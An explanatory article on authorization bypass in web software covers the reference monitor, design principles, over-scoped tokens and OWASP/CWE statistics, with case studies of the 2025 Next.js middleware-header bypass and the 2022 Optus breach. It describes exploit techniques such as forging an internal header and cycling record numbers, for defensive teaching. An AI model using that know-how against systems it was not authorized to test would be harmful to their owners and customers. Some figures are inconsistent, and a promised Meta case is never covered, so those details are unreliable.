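# Authorization bypass in software systems: skipped checks, permissive defaults and over-scoped tokens, with defences for AI agents

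## How software decides who may do what, and how an action escapes the decision

Authorization is the part of computer security that decides whether a user or program may carry out a particular action. It keeps one customer of an email service out of another's mailbox, and it stops a bank cashier from approving her own loan. An authorization bypass happens when a system carries out an action that no valid decision allowed. Often a fairly ordinary request is enough, and the attacker doesn't have to break encryption or guess a password.

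Engineers have had to control who may do what on a computer for as long as people have shared computers. Many of the ideas they use come from two 1970s texts on shared mainframes, and these ideas apply without much change to a website with millions of accounts. They also apply to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own sequence of actions to reach a goal. If an agent can delete a database, for example, engineers still need to ask who authorized it to do so.

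### One request, from the click to the deletion

Suppose Dana, a clerk at a small company, clicks a button to delete invoice 1025 in the company's web application. Her browser sends the server a message containing the operation (delete), the record number (1025) and a credential that the server issued when she logged in.

The server first identifies who is asking by looking up the credential, which belongs to Dana's account. This step is authentication, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Dana is the principal, meaning the person, program or agent on whose behalf the request is made.

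Authorization is the separate decision about whether Dana may delete this invoice. It depends on facts that her login does not supply: whether invoice 1025 belongs to her company, whether clerks may delete invoices or only view them, and whether the accountant has already closed the month. The gate is the code that obtains this decision and enforces it. If the decision is to allow the deletion, the gate passes the request to the effector, the component that changes or reveals something in the world. Here, the effector is the database command that removes the invoice.

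The effector usually does no checking of its own. A web application typically connects to its database under one account that can delete any customer's invoices, so the delete command works for anyone who can reach it. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. *CWE-862*, its entry for missing authorization, notes that a database may limit medical records to one database user, although each record is meant only for one patient and that patient's doctor. Unless someone builds this narrower rule into the database, only the application's own code can enforce it.

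Developers easily confuse authentication with authorization, and the common abbreviation "auth" adds to the confusion because it could stand for either. MITRE discourages the abbreviation in a CWE entry that also illustrates the mix-up with a small bulletin board program. The program requires a valid username and password, then displays whichever private message the request names. It never checks whether the logged-in user is the message's recipient, so any member can read everyone's messages.

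The program lacks object-level authorization, a check that the caller may act on this particular record. Roles do not provide this check. If Dana and a clerk at a rival firm both use the application, a rule that "clerks may delete invoices" lets each delete the other's invoices. MITRE recommends role-based access control but warns that it may not protect users from others who hold the same role.

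### What counts as a bypass

The decision can be written as a function:

decide(principal, action, resource, context) = allow or deny

The simplest version of the function is a table lookup. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) draws a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program), and the permitted operations in each cell. If M is the table, decide returns allow exactly when the action appears in M[principal, resource].

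The fourth argument, context, covers what such a table leaves out. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an owner who wants a file accessible only on weekdays between nine and four, and another who wants changes allowed only if two users agree. In the invoice example, the context might include whether the month is closed.

A bypass is an effect that occurs without a valid allow, whether or not anyone meant harm. If Dana has the right to delete invoice 1025 but her request takes a path with no gate, her deletion is still a bypass. This seems right, because the code will treat the next person on that path the same way, even if that person has no rights at all.

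"Valid" is the hardest part of the definition to pin down. An allow for invoice 1024 does not cover invoice 1025, and an allow that the system computed last week, before Dana left the company, no longer covers anything. An allow for some other program does not cover Dana merely because that program acts at her request. Somebody must also have meant to grant the permission. This condition is open to challenge because intentions do not appear in the code, and an engineer could fairly object that a gate which followed its configuration did its job and that the fault lay in the configuration. But without this condition, the definition would leave out every case in which a careless default or an overly generous credential let the damage through, even though the owner loses the data either way.

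### The reference monitor

Anderson wrote his study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. His panel instead assumed that a malicious user had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. A hostile customer of a web application is in a similar position, except that they can't write and run programs on the system.

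The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for anything that implements it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The check must be tamper-proof, because its answer would be worthless if Dana's request could edit the table of permissions or switch the check off. The system must also always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, Anderson argues, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A nightly clean-up script that deletes old invoices directly from the database is therefore part of the security apparatus, whether or not its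 author intended that. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly and that the system always invokes it.

Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a reference monitor of a sort, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Anderson pointed out that if the supervisor itself counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long and nobody could analyse it completely. Penetration exercises against GCOS III had also succeeded, which showed that it could not protect itself. He thought a similar criticism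 applied to every other commercial system of the time.

Many web applications would do no better on this test, because their access control often consists of separate checks, one in each function that handles a request, within a large codebase that changes every week.

The reference monitor concept also explicitly assumes positive identification of all users at all times, physical security, and protected communications. Even a perfect reference monitor will therefore grant Dana's access to a thief who presents her credential.

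### Three design principles

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Three of them recur throughout the subject.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected resource. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of a protection system, and they apply it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In a modern application, that would include password resets, administrators' consoles and restored backups. They also distrust saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since. The principle depends on authentication, because the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

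The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that software should refuse a request when no rule applies. This is default-deny, and the alternative, default-allow, lets the request through. Saltzer and Schroeder's best argument for default-deny is that people are more likely to notice mistakes. Suppose an administrator forgets to write a rule for deleting invoices. With default-deny, Dana cannot do her work and complains the same morning, but with default-allow, everyone can delete invoices and nobody has a reason to complain. Ordinary testing is bad at finding bypasses for the same reason. Normal use does not include attempts at forbidden actions, so an unwanted path can stay open for years while every feature works. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency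 exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in emergencies.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its task needs. It limits the damage from an initial mistake but does not prevent the mistake. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of these principles as absolute. They recommended treating a violation as a symptom of potential trouble that calls for careful review. Security guides today often present the same principles more strictly, but the weaker claim is probably more usable. Every real system has some exception to complete mediation, so it is important that its designers know where the exceptions are.

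### Bearer tokens and scopes

After Dana logs in, the server gives her browser a token, a string of characters that the browser attaches to each later request so that she doesn't have to retype her password. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that they work for whoever presents them. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a close ancestor, the capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may access the one object named on it. A modern token may give access to thousands of objects. The set of operations and resources for which a token is valid is its scope. The issuer normally sets the scope, and often an expiry date, when creating the token. One token might allow reading one company's invoices until midnight, and another might allow everything Dana can do, indefinitely. A token that permits more operations, resources, time or recipients than its task requires is over-scoped.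 The excess matters when a program makes a mistake or a stranger gets a copy of the token. Saltzer and Schroeder compare objects that share one protection to diamonds in a vault, where anyone who has the combination can take any of them.

A scope also does not replace object-level authorization. A scope that permits deleting invoices does not specify whose invoices, so the gate must check on each request whether the caller may delete that particular invoice.

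### Four routes to a bypass

The table lists four ways an action can escape a valid decision, each needing a different repair, with the nearest CWE entry for each. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in the catalogue, but the catalogue is not organised around these four routes, and the fit is sometimes loose.

| Route | Example | Nearest CWE entry |
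| --- | --- | --- |
| The software makes no decision | The bulk-delete page removes invoice 1025 without calling the gate. | CWE-862, Missing Authorization |
| A default makes the decision | No rule mentions deleting invoices, and the software permits whatever no rule mentions. | CWE-1188, Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default |
| A token permits more than the task | A program that only prints invoices holds a token that can also delete them, and one day it does. | CWE-266, Incorrect Privilege Assignment |
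| The decision concerns the wrong principal | Dana asks a clean-up service to delete the invoice, and the gate checks the service's rights instead of hers. | CWE-441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ("Confused Deputy") |

In the simplest kind of bypass, the software never makes an authorization decision. The products MITRE lists under CWE-862 include a web application that let any logged-in user reset administrators' passwords, and a WordPress chatbot plug-in that gave out a secret key without checking who requested it. According to MITRE, one typical cause is that a program written for a single user is later opened to many, so its functions were written when there was no one to restrict. A more specific entry under CWE-862, "Not Using Complete Mediation", is named after the 1975 principle. A related entry covers alternate paths, where one route to a resource is protected and another is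 not.

Bad defaults mostly come from a wish to be helpful. MITRE's *CWE-1188* explains that developers often ship a product as open and easy to use as possible and assume that the administrator will tighten it afterwards, which sometimes does not happen. The entry's code example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A program sets a variable to "true" when a login succeeds, but never sets it to "false" beforehand. An old feature of the PHP programming language filled such empty variables with values from the incoming request, so a visitor could supply the "true" without logging in. Adding one line that sets the variable to "false" at the start fixes this. The line between a bad default and a missing check is blurry. For example, MITRE lists a gateway whose authorization settings defaulted to "Allow" under CWE-862, its category for missing authorization.

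When a token is over-scoped, the authorization check still runs and correctly applies the token's scope, so testing the check will find nothing wrong. The mistake happened earlier, when someone issued the token. CWE-266 (Incorrect Privilege Assignment) is the nearest entry by name, but it covers privileges in general, not tokens specifically.

The gate also runs when its decision concerns the wrong principal, and the permissions themselves may be sensible. The clean-up service needs the right to delete invoices, but Dana, who lacks that right, is using it through the service. A program is a confused deputy when a less privileged party induces it to use its own authority on that party's behalf.

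Besides these four cases, a gate can check the right request for the right principal and still reach the wrong decision because its rule has a bug. The catalogue lists this separately as CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization. MITRE's examples include a product that treated entries denying access as if they granted it.

### How common the fault is

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, ranks broken access control first, as did the previous edition in 2021. It reports that "on average, 3.73% of applications tested" had one or more of the 40 CWE weaknesses in the category, and this is the figure people quote most often. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications, and most of the contributors are security-testing companies.

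That percentage measures how widespread the weaknesses are among tested applications. OWASP asked its contributors how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as an application with four. The percentage does not directly measure attacks.

The 3.74% seems to be an average across the category's 40 weaknesses, although OWASP's sentence reads as if about one application in 27 had some access-control fault. OWASP's introduction omits the detailed figures that suggest this, along with the widely repeated count of 1.8 million occurrences, but a blog post that borrows OWASP's title, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), reproduces the table. It lists 1,839,701 occurrences, an average incidence of 3.74%, a maximum incidence of 20.15% and an average coverage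 of 42.93%. Suppose that coverage means the share of applications that testers examined for a given weakness, and that incidence means the share of those in which they found it. Then 2.8 million applications, times 40 weaknesses, times 42.93%, times 3.74%, comes to about 1.8 million, which is close enough to the published total to make this reading convincing.

On that reading, testers found each of the 40 weaknesses in an average of 3.73% of the applications they examined for it. Each of the 1.8 million occurrences is one weakness found in one application. OWASP's introduction does not give the share of applications with at least one of the 40 weaknesses. That share could be a good deal higher than 3.73%, but it cannot exceed about two thirds, because 1.84 million occurrences can involve at most 1.84 million of the 2.8 million applications.

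Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as also saying that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. This exceeds the ceiling above, so the two figures cannot both be simple shares of the same applications, and the 100% looks like the weaker one.

OWASP bases its ranking on how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm results, as well as on the percentage. Cryptographic failures, for example, have a higher percentage (3.80%) than the first-ranked category but rank fourth, behind security misconfiguration (3.00%) in second place.

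The category also overlaps only partly with authorization bypass. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists all 40 members, including sensitive information left in source-code comments and links that redirect visitors to untrusted sites. The list includes CWE-862 and CWE-441 but omits CWE-1188 and CWE-266, the nearest entries for bad defaults and over-scoped tokens. The statistic therefore excludes those two, although it includes Incorrect Default Permissions (CWE-276), which is related to CWE-1188.

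Testing probably also misses many authorization flaws. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and missing authorization is hard to test that way. MITRE rates automated source-code analysis as having "Limited" effectiveness against it. Some functions are public on purpose, so when a tool finds no check, someone who knows what the application is for has to decide whether there should be one.

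Missing authorization ranked fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, up five places from the year before (SecurityWeek, 2025). The list draws on 39,080 public vulnerability reports, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Incorrect Privilege Assignment and Incorrect Default Permissions head MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2025), the list of weaknesses that narrowly missed the 25. Missing authorization's high rank is better evidence than its rise, because MITRE stopped folding specific weaknesses into broader ones that year, which can move an entry a long way. For example, Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) fell from 15th place to just outside the list with 219 reports, but could have had as many as 633 under the old method.

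## Next.js, 2025: a check that an incoming request could switch off

In March 2025 the software company Vercel disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-29927) in Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. Anyone on the internet could make the framework skip a site's login check by adding one line to a request. This worked even if the check was written correctly, because the framework never ran it.

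Vercel maintains Next.js and also sells hosting for sites built with it.

### One check in front of every page

Middleware in Next.js is a function that the developer writes once and the framework runs before producing a page. It can let a request through, alter it, or redirect the visitor.

Suppose Dana's invoicing application has sixty pages. Without middleware, its developers have to put a login check in every page, and eventually someone will add a new page and forget the check. With middleware, a single function looks for Dana's session cookie, which holds her credential in her browser, and sends anyone without one to the login page. New pages get the check automatically unless someone exempts them. Because the function covers the whole application, it looks like an easy way to get complete mediation.

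### How the framework came to skip it

Middleware sometimes needs to fetch something from its own application, for example a list of account settings. That fetch is also a request to the application, so the framework would run the middleware on it, the middleware would fetch the settings again, and the process would never end. Next.js prevented this with an internal header. Headers are named lines of information that accompany every web request, and cookies travel in one of them. The guard worked like this:

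1. The middleware runs on a visitor's request and fetches something from its own application.
2. The framework adds the internal header to this second request, to record that the middleware has already run.
3. The server receives the second request, reads the header and skips the middleware.
4. The server goes on to produce the page, just as it would if the middleware had approved the request.

Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that middleware ran in a separate process from the page-rendering code, so the framework needed a way to pass a record of what one process had done to the other.

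Whoever sends a web request chooses its headers, so an outsider could add the internal header to an ordinary request and go straight to step 3. Willison (2025), in *Next.js and the corrupt middleware*, reproduces a short piece of the framework code, which compares the header with the middleware's name but does not check who sent it. The name was easy to guess because it depended on where the middleware file sat in the project, and there are only a few conventional places.

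Newer versions had a slightly different guard. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Understanding CVE-2025-29927* (2025), version 15 counted how often the middleware appeared in the header and stopped running it once the count reached a limit. Limiting recursion is sensible, but Next.js let requests that reached the limit through unchecked. If it had returned an error instead, a forged header would only have made the attacker's own request fail. The older guard could not simply return an error, because the header also marked legitimate fetches that needed a response.

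### Why a page with its own check stayed safe

Here is a simplified version of the invoice page before and after a developer gives it a check of its own.

```
BEFORE: only the middleware checks

middleware(request):
    if there is no valid session, send the visitor to the login page

invoicePage(request):
    return the invoices of the company named in the address

AFTER: the page checks as well

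invoicePage(request):
    session = verifySession(request)   // no valid session: stop here
    return the invoices of session.company
```

A stranger who forges the header skips the middleware in both versions. The first version has no other check, so the page returns the invoices. In the second, forging the header hasn't logged the stranger in, so verifySession finds no session and stops.

The second version also adds object-level authorization, which the original page lacked whether or not the middleware ran. It takes the company from Dana's session, so she can't see a rival firm's invoices by changing the URL.

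OSV's *GHSA-f82v-jwr5-mffw* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. The score reflects a simple attack that works over the network and requires neither an account nor any action by a victim. It also reflects high harm to confidentiality and integrity, and none to availability. The rating fits an application that relies entirely on middleware for its checks, but the practical severity would be far lower if every page did its own.

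### Versions and dates

The flaw affected four supported or recently supported major versions, plus late releases of version 11, for which GitHub lists only a workaround: block outside requests that carry the header before they reach the application. Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) gives these fixes:

| Version | Affected releases | Date of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.x | before 15.2.3 | 18 March 2025 |
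| 14.x | before 14.2.25 | 17 March 2025 |
| 13.x | before 13.5.9 | 22 March 2025 |
| 12.x | before 12.3.5 | 23 March 2025 |

The security researchers Rachid Allam and Yasser Allam reported the flaw on 27 February. Their first report concerned version 12, so Vercel gave it a low priority. On 1 March they wrote that newer versions were vulnerable too, but this email started a new thread and Vercel was slow to act on it. Vercel's security team began investigating on 5 March and passed the report to the Next.js engineers on 14 March, fifteen days after it arrived. The engineers confirmed the flaw the same day and released the first fix three days later.

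The two official accounts differ on when the engineers wrote the fix. According to the Next.js notice, they pushed patches on 14 March, whereas Vercel's postmortem dates the opening of the change for review to 17 March. The accounts agree on the release dates.

Vercel made the flaw public on 21 March. Sites on version 13 waited about 35 hours for a patch and sites on version 12 about 44 hours, though they could use the header workaround in the meantime. Vercel had planned to leave version 13 unpatched under its new support policy, but made an exception after users complained. It also concedes that it should have done more to warn other hosting companies and the firms that sell login software.

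### Why Vercel's and Netlify's customers were unaffected

The flaw exposed sites whose owners ran the standard Next.js server themselves. On Vercel's own hosting, a separate system handles routing (deciding which code should answer a request), and it did not use the vulnerable logic in the Next.js server. Vercel describes its hosting as "incidentally invulnerable". Netlify, a competing host, and Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code on Cloudflare's network, had separated their routing in the same way. Netlify later added tests to confirm that a forged header could not make a request skip the middleware.

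Sites exported as plain files were also safe, but only because they have no running server and therefore no middleware.

The same application could therefore be safe on one host and vulnerable on another, and its developer could not have seen this in its code. Moving a site from Vercel to a rented server would have removed the protection even if the login check stayed the same. Vercel added to the confusion by mentioning its firewall in its first customer notice, although the firewall was not what protected customers.

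### A signal that means "already checked"

The server treated the internal header as proof that a check had already taken place, no matter who sent it. This fails two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, since an outsider could tamper with the mechanism and the system did not always invoke it. In general, callers must not be able to mark their own requests as already checked.

Engineers can follow this rule in several ways. They can keep the signal out of the request, for example by storing it in the server's memory, although this is harder when two processes share the work. They can delete the header from every outside request, which works only if all outside traffic passes through the component that deletes it. Or they can attach a proof that outsiders can't produce.

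Next.js chose to require proof that the header came from its own server. The patched server generates a random identifier, attaches it to its own internal requests, and discards the header from any request that lacks the right identifier. An outsider would have to guess eight random bytes, which is not practical.

But the identifier is effectively a bearer token, so it is only useful as proof if outsiders don't have it, and Next.js soon leaked it. Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218* says the framework attached the identifier to every request its middleware made, including requests to other companies' servers. If an application's middleware called an outside mapping service, that service received the identifier. The identifier also stayed the same across many requests, so the recipient could presumably have reused it to pass off its own requests as internal. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30218* (2025), from Spain's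 national cybersecurity institute, rates this second flaw as low severity, and Next.js fixed it within weeks of the first. That rating seems right, because an attacker would have to run or compromise a service that the application already called.

### Whose fault was it?

Vercel wrote in its postmortem, "We do not recommend Middleware to be the sole method of protecting routes". Critics reply that Vercel's documentation had encouraged developers to rely on middleware alone.

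The documentation of the time supports both sides. *Authentication*, the Next.js guide for version 14, dates from April 2024, almost a year before the disclosure. Its authorization section starts with protecting routes with middleware. It recommends applying middleware to all routes except public pages and checking roles and permissions there, and it gives a full code sample. The guide warns only after this sample that middleware "should not be the sole line of defense in protecting your data" and that most security checks belong where the application reads or changes data. It then shows how to add checks to individual server functions.

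Even without the forged header, a developer who copied the sample and read no further would have had weak protection. The sample checks that a cookie with a particular name exists but not that it is genuine, and any visitor can create a cookie. It also exempts every address that begins with "api", where many applications put the functions that return and change data.

Vercel's statement is accurate, but the critics are right about the emphasis. The pattern was common enough for the login company Okta to publish *Next.js CVE-2025-29927*, which tells customers to search their code for places where authorization depends on middleware alone. It illustrates the problem with code for two versions of Okta's own Next.js library.

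Following Vercel's advice about extra checks could limit the damage from the flaw, but that advice does not excuse the flaw. Next.js offered a function that was supposed to run before every matching page, and developers could reasonably expect it to run.

### Checks at the edge and checks beside the data

An application can check authorization at its edge, for example in middleware, before a request reaches any page, or in the code that reads or changes a record. Next.js's advice has shifted partly towards the second approach.

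Next.js (2025) renamed middleware "proxy" in version 16, released in October 2025. *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* explains that developers confused it with the middleware in Express.js, another web framework, which could encourage misuse. Next.js now recommends the feature only as a last resort.

The current Next.js authentication guide makes the proxy check optional and calls it "optimistic". The proxy runs on every route, including pages the browser preloads in case the visitor opens them, so a database query each time would slow the site down. The guide therefore tells developers to read only the cookie there. A cookie usually won't show that Dana's employer revoked her access at noon or who owns invoice 1025, which limits what the proxy can check.

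For the main checks, the guide recommends a data access layer, a set of functions through which all the application's code reads and changes data. Each function verifies the session before it touches the database, so when a developer adds a new page, the check runs whenever that page requests data. This addresses the best argument for middleware, that people forget checks they have to repeat, but only if no code queries the database directly. Central policy engines and routes denied by default also protect against forgotten checks.

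The guide makes one exception, for pages that are identical for every reader, such as an article behind a paywall. Next.js may build these pages in advance. When it does, no code fetches data on request, so no data access layer runs to check the reader's access. The guide recommends checking in the proxy instead, which may be the only check these pages have.

Edge checks can also fail without a forged header. The edge has to work out which page a request will reach, and its result can differ from the page the application actually serves. GitHub's *Authorization bypass in Next.js* (2024) describes a flaw, disclosed three months before the header problem, that let requests bypass middleware that authorised them by the page's path. Corgea's *Next.js has a Middleware / Proxy bypass in App Router applications* reports a similar flaw from 2026, with a severity of 7.5. Next.js makes alternative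 addresses for some pages so that browsers can load them in advance, and the rule for when to run the middleware did not match those addresses. A request to one of them could therefore reach a protected page without the check. OSV's *GHSA-492v-c6pp-mqqv* (2026) records another flaw, rated 8.1, in which crafted parameters in the address could defeat middleware that protected certain pages. A check beside the data is much less exposed to such mistakes, because it runs however the request arrived.

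Developers can also open such a gap themselves. Next.js' *proxy.js*, the current technical reference, warns that moving a server function to another route can silently remove the proxy's coverage, and tells developers to check permissions inside each function. Yet the same page lists authentication among the things the proxy is particularly useful for. Vercel's *Proxy and Protected Routes*, a lesson updated in May 2026, calls the proxy "perfect for session refresh and route protection". Someone who learned Next.js from that lesson could easily repeat the 2025 arrangement.

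### Attacks after the disclosure

Attackers began looking for vulnerable sites soon after 21 March. Akamai's *Detecting and Mitigating an Authorization Bypass Vulnerability in Next.js* reports initial attempts to exploit the flaw. On 28 March, Datadog Security Labs reported relatively few scans, which it described as generally ineffective and poorly targeted. Most of the distinct header values it saw were normal, because Next.js and some hosting providers use the header themselves, so counting every request with the header as an attack would have overestimated the number of attacks.

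Nobody seems to have a reliable count of exposed sites. DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, began scanning the internet on 25 March. DIVD's *Next.js Middleware Authorization Bypass* (2025) says the group closed the case because it could not reliably recognise a vulnerable site. Applications differ too much in design, and a page that loads without a login may have lost its check or may be public.

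Neither Vercel's postmortem nor Datadog's analysis attributes a breach to the flaw. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since both appeared within about a week of the disclosure. A successful attack would also be hard to detect. It involves no failed logins or stolen password, and web servers often don't log the header that would reveal the attack, so in the logs it could look like an ordinary page visit.

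## Optus, 2022, and Meta, 2026: a check missing on one of two paths

In September 2022 an attacker copied the personal details of about 9.5 million people from Optus, an Australian telephone and internet company. In April and May 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts after a support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner, emailed them password reset links for accounts that weren't theirs. Neither attack needed a stolen password. Both companies had meant to check such requests, but the check did not work on one of the paths a request could take.

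In each case, a working object-level check on that path would have stopped the attack.

### From invoice 1024 to invoice 1025

Suppose Dana is looking at her company's invoice 1024, and the page's address ends in that number. She changes the number to 1025 and presses Enter. Invoice 1025 belongs to a rival firm, and she will see it unless a line of code checks that she is allowed to.

```
BEFORE: any logged-in user can read any invoice

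showInvoice(request):
    user = verifySession(request)      // not logged in: stop here
    invoice = findInvoice(request.number)
    return invoice

AFTER: users can read only their own company's invoices

showInvoice(request):
    user = verifySession(request)
    invoice = findInvoice(request.number)
    if invoice.company is not user.company, refuse    // the missing line
    return invoice
```

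Both versions check that Dana has logged in. The first doesn't check which company she belongs to, so it returns any invoice to any logged-in customer. The extra line in the second compares the invoice's company with hers and stops if they differ. A developer could get the same result by searching for invoice 1025 only among her company's invoices, because the search would find nothing.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, traces the fault to checks that cover access to a function but not to the object it acts on. Role-based rules leave the same gap.

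Developers leave the line out because they assume that Dana will only request her own invoices, since those are the only ones the application shows her links to. OWASP's *API1:2023 (Broken Object Level Authorization)* explains that servers usually don't keep full track of what each client is doing, and rely instead on the identifiers the client sends. But Dana can make her browser send any number, just as an outsider could add the internal header to a Next.js request.

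Replacing 1024 and 1025 with long random identifiers makes them harder to guess but does not fix the fault, because anyone who gets an identifier, perhaps from a forwarded email, can still open someone else's invoice. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* points out that predictable numbers make the damage worse. A program can count upwards and collect every record in the database.

OWASP wrote its entry for APIs, the interfaces through which programs such as phone apps and web pages request data. Each operation an API offers has its own address, called an endpoint. OWASP says that every endpoint that receives a record's identifier and acts on that record needs the check. A large application may have hundreds of endpoints, and forgetting the check on one can expose everything.

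Optus seems to have had two of the problems on OWASP's 2023 list of API risks. Broken object-level authorization ranks first, and "Improper Inventory Management", which includes endpoints that a company has forgotten it is running, ranks ninth.

### Two addresses for the same customer data

Most of the public detail about the Optus breach comes from a lawsuit by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications regulator. ACMA filed its statement of the case in the Federal Court on 22 May 2024, and a partly redacted version became public in June. Optus says it will defend the case, so much of what follows is allegation, but the company has confirmed the central fact that the attacker exploited a "historical coding error".

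Optus had built APIs that let customers retrieve their own data through two internet addresses, the company's main website and a subdomain (a separate address under the same name). At first customers had to authenticate to get their data, according to CSO Online's *Optus breach occurred due to a coding error alleges ACMA*, which is also the source for the first four dates below. The times of the attack come from EFTM (2024), an Australian technology site, and the date of the final shutdown comes from iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*.

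| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2017 | Access controls protect the customer data |
| September 2018 | A code change introduces an error that makes the controls ineffective |
| June 2020 | Both addresses become reachable from the internet |
| August 2021 | Optus finds and fixes the error on the main website only |
| 17 September 2022 | The attack begins |
| 19 September 2022, 8 p.m. | Optus notices the attack |
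| 20 September 2022, 3.45 a.m. | Optus blocks traffic to the server |
| 21 September 2022 | Optus takes the endpoint offline |

Accounts of the early history differ. Croft (2024), in *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack*, writes that the API was vulnerable from 20 April 2017, but that is probably when the controls were put in place, since the error came later. Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach* says the subdomain was dormant from 2017. In the passage that reporters quote most, ACMA says it sat "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years".

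For the first 21 months, outsiders could not exploit the error because they could not reach the API. In June 2020, Optus connected the API to the internet, which made the error exploitable. This required no change to the faulty code, so a review that looked only at code changes would have missed it. The subdomain then stayed open for about 27 months.

Before ACMA's filing, press reports attributed the breach to an endpoint with no authentication. ACMA alleges that Optus had access controls and accidentally broke one of them. This is a somewhat different failure, because people at Optus could reasonably have believed that the API had a check, as it did in the original design.

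### Why the repair reached only one address

*Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* (Abbott, 2024) describes three points at which ACMA says Optus could have found the error. The first was in 2018, when the faulty code went through review and testing before release, the second in 2020, when the API became reachable from the internet, and the third in August 2021, when Optus found the same error on its main website.

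The third missed chance looks the worst, because by August 2021 Optus knew what the error was and where it had occurred once. It only needed to look for other places with the same code. The first two misses are easier to understand, since reviewers often overlook a subtle mistake in new code, and whoever connected the API to the internet may have had no reason to doubt its controls.

ACMA alleges that Optus "did not detect or fix that same issue" on the subdomain. Neither Abbott nor iTnews reports why. Fixing a single copy of the access control shared by both addresses would have protected both, so Optus must have made the repair somewhere that affected only the main website, such as a separate copy of the code or a separate configuration.

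It probably also mattered that no one was using the subdomain. When a service is in use, customers complain if it behaves oddly, and developers look at its code whenever they add a feature. An abandoned endpoint gets neither kind of attention, although it may have the same access to the customer database as the one in use. ACMA argues that Optus should have decommissioned the subdomain because it had no need for it. That would have been a better repair than correcting the code because it would have removed any possibility of a faulty check there.

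Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has also sued Optus. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus* lists "clear ownership and responsibility over internet-facing domains" first in its advice to other organisations, and also advises them to make sure that each request for customers' personal information is authorised. The order suggests that the regulator thinks nobody clearly owned the subdomain, but it has not proved this in court.

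### Three days in September 2022

CPO Magazine reports that the error let attackers retrieve customers' information without authentication by cycling through numbers in the web address. The invoice example works the same way, except that the attacker there is logged in. A separate object-level check would have helped even though the main control had failed, because a request from someone who isn't logged in has no customer to match against the record.

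ACMA said the attack was "not highly sophisticated" and relied on "a simple process of trial and error". Michael Venter, then Optus's interim chief executive, instead blamed a "motivated and determined criminal" who imitated normal customer activity and rotated through tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since getting in may have been easy while staying unnoticed took some work. If the attacker used 50,000 internet addresses, each would have had to fetch an average of only 190 people's records over three days. That is two or three an hour, much like an ordinary customer's traffic, so counting requests from each address would reveal nothing unusual.

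The total was highly unusual, however. The attack lasted at most 76 hours, so the attacker collected the details of at least 125,000 people an hour on average. Optus took nearly eight hours to block the attack after noticing it, enough time at that rate to collect the details of almost a million more people. An endpoint that no one used should also have had almost no legitimate traffic, so Optus could have treated a few hundred requests as a sign of an attack without having to distinguish attackers from customers.

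The 9.5 million people included former customers. The data included names, dates of birth, home addresses and phone numbers. For 2.47 million people it also included identity document details, such as passport or driver's licence numbers, according to Mi3's *Optus failed to protect customers, ACMA court documents reveal* (2024). The details of 10,200 customers appeared on the dark web. Optus has reimbursed 20,071 people for replacing their documents.

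### What the courts have decided

No court had ruled by April 2026 on whether Optus broke the law. The main decision so far concerns a report that Optus commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte after the breach and tried to keep confidential. Optus lost that argument on appeal, according to Capital Brief's *ACMA presses for Optus data breach report in Federal Court*, and the judge told it to expect to hand the report to ACMA. Lawyers for customers suing Optus in a class action have received a copy.

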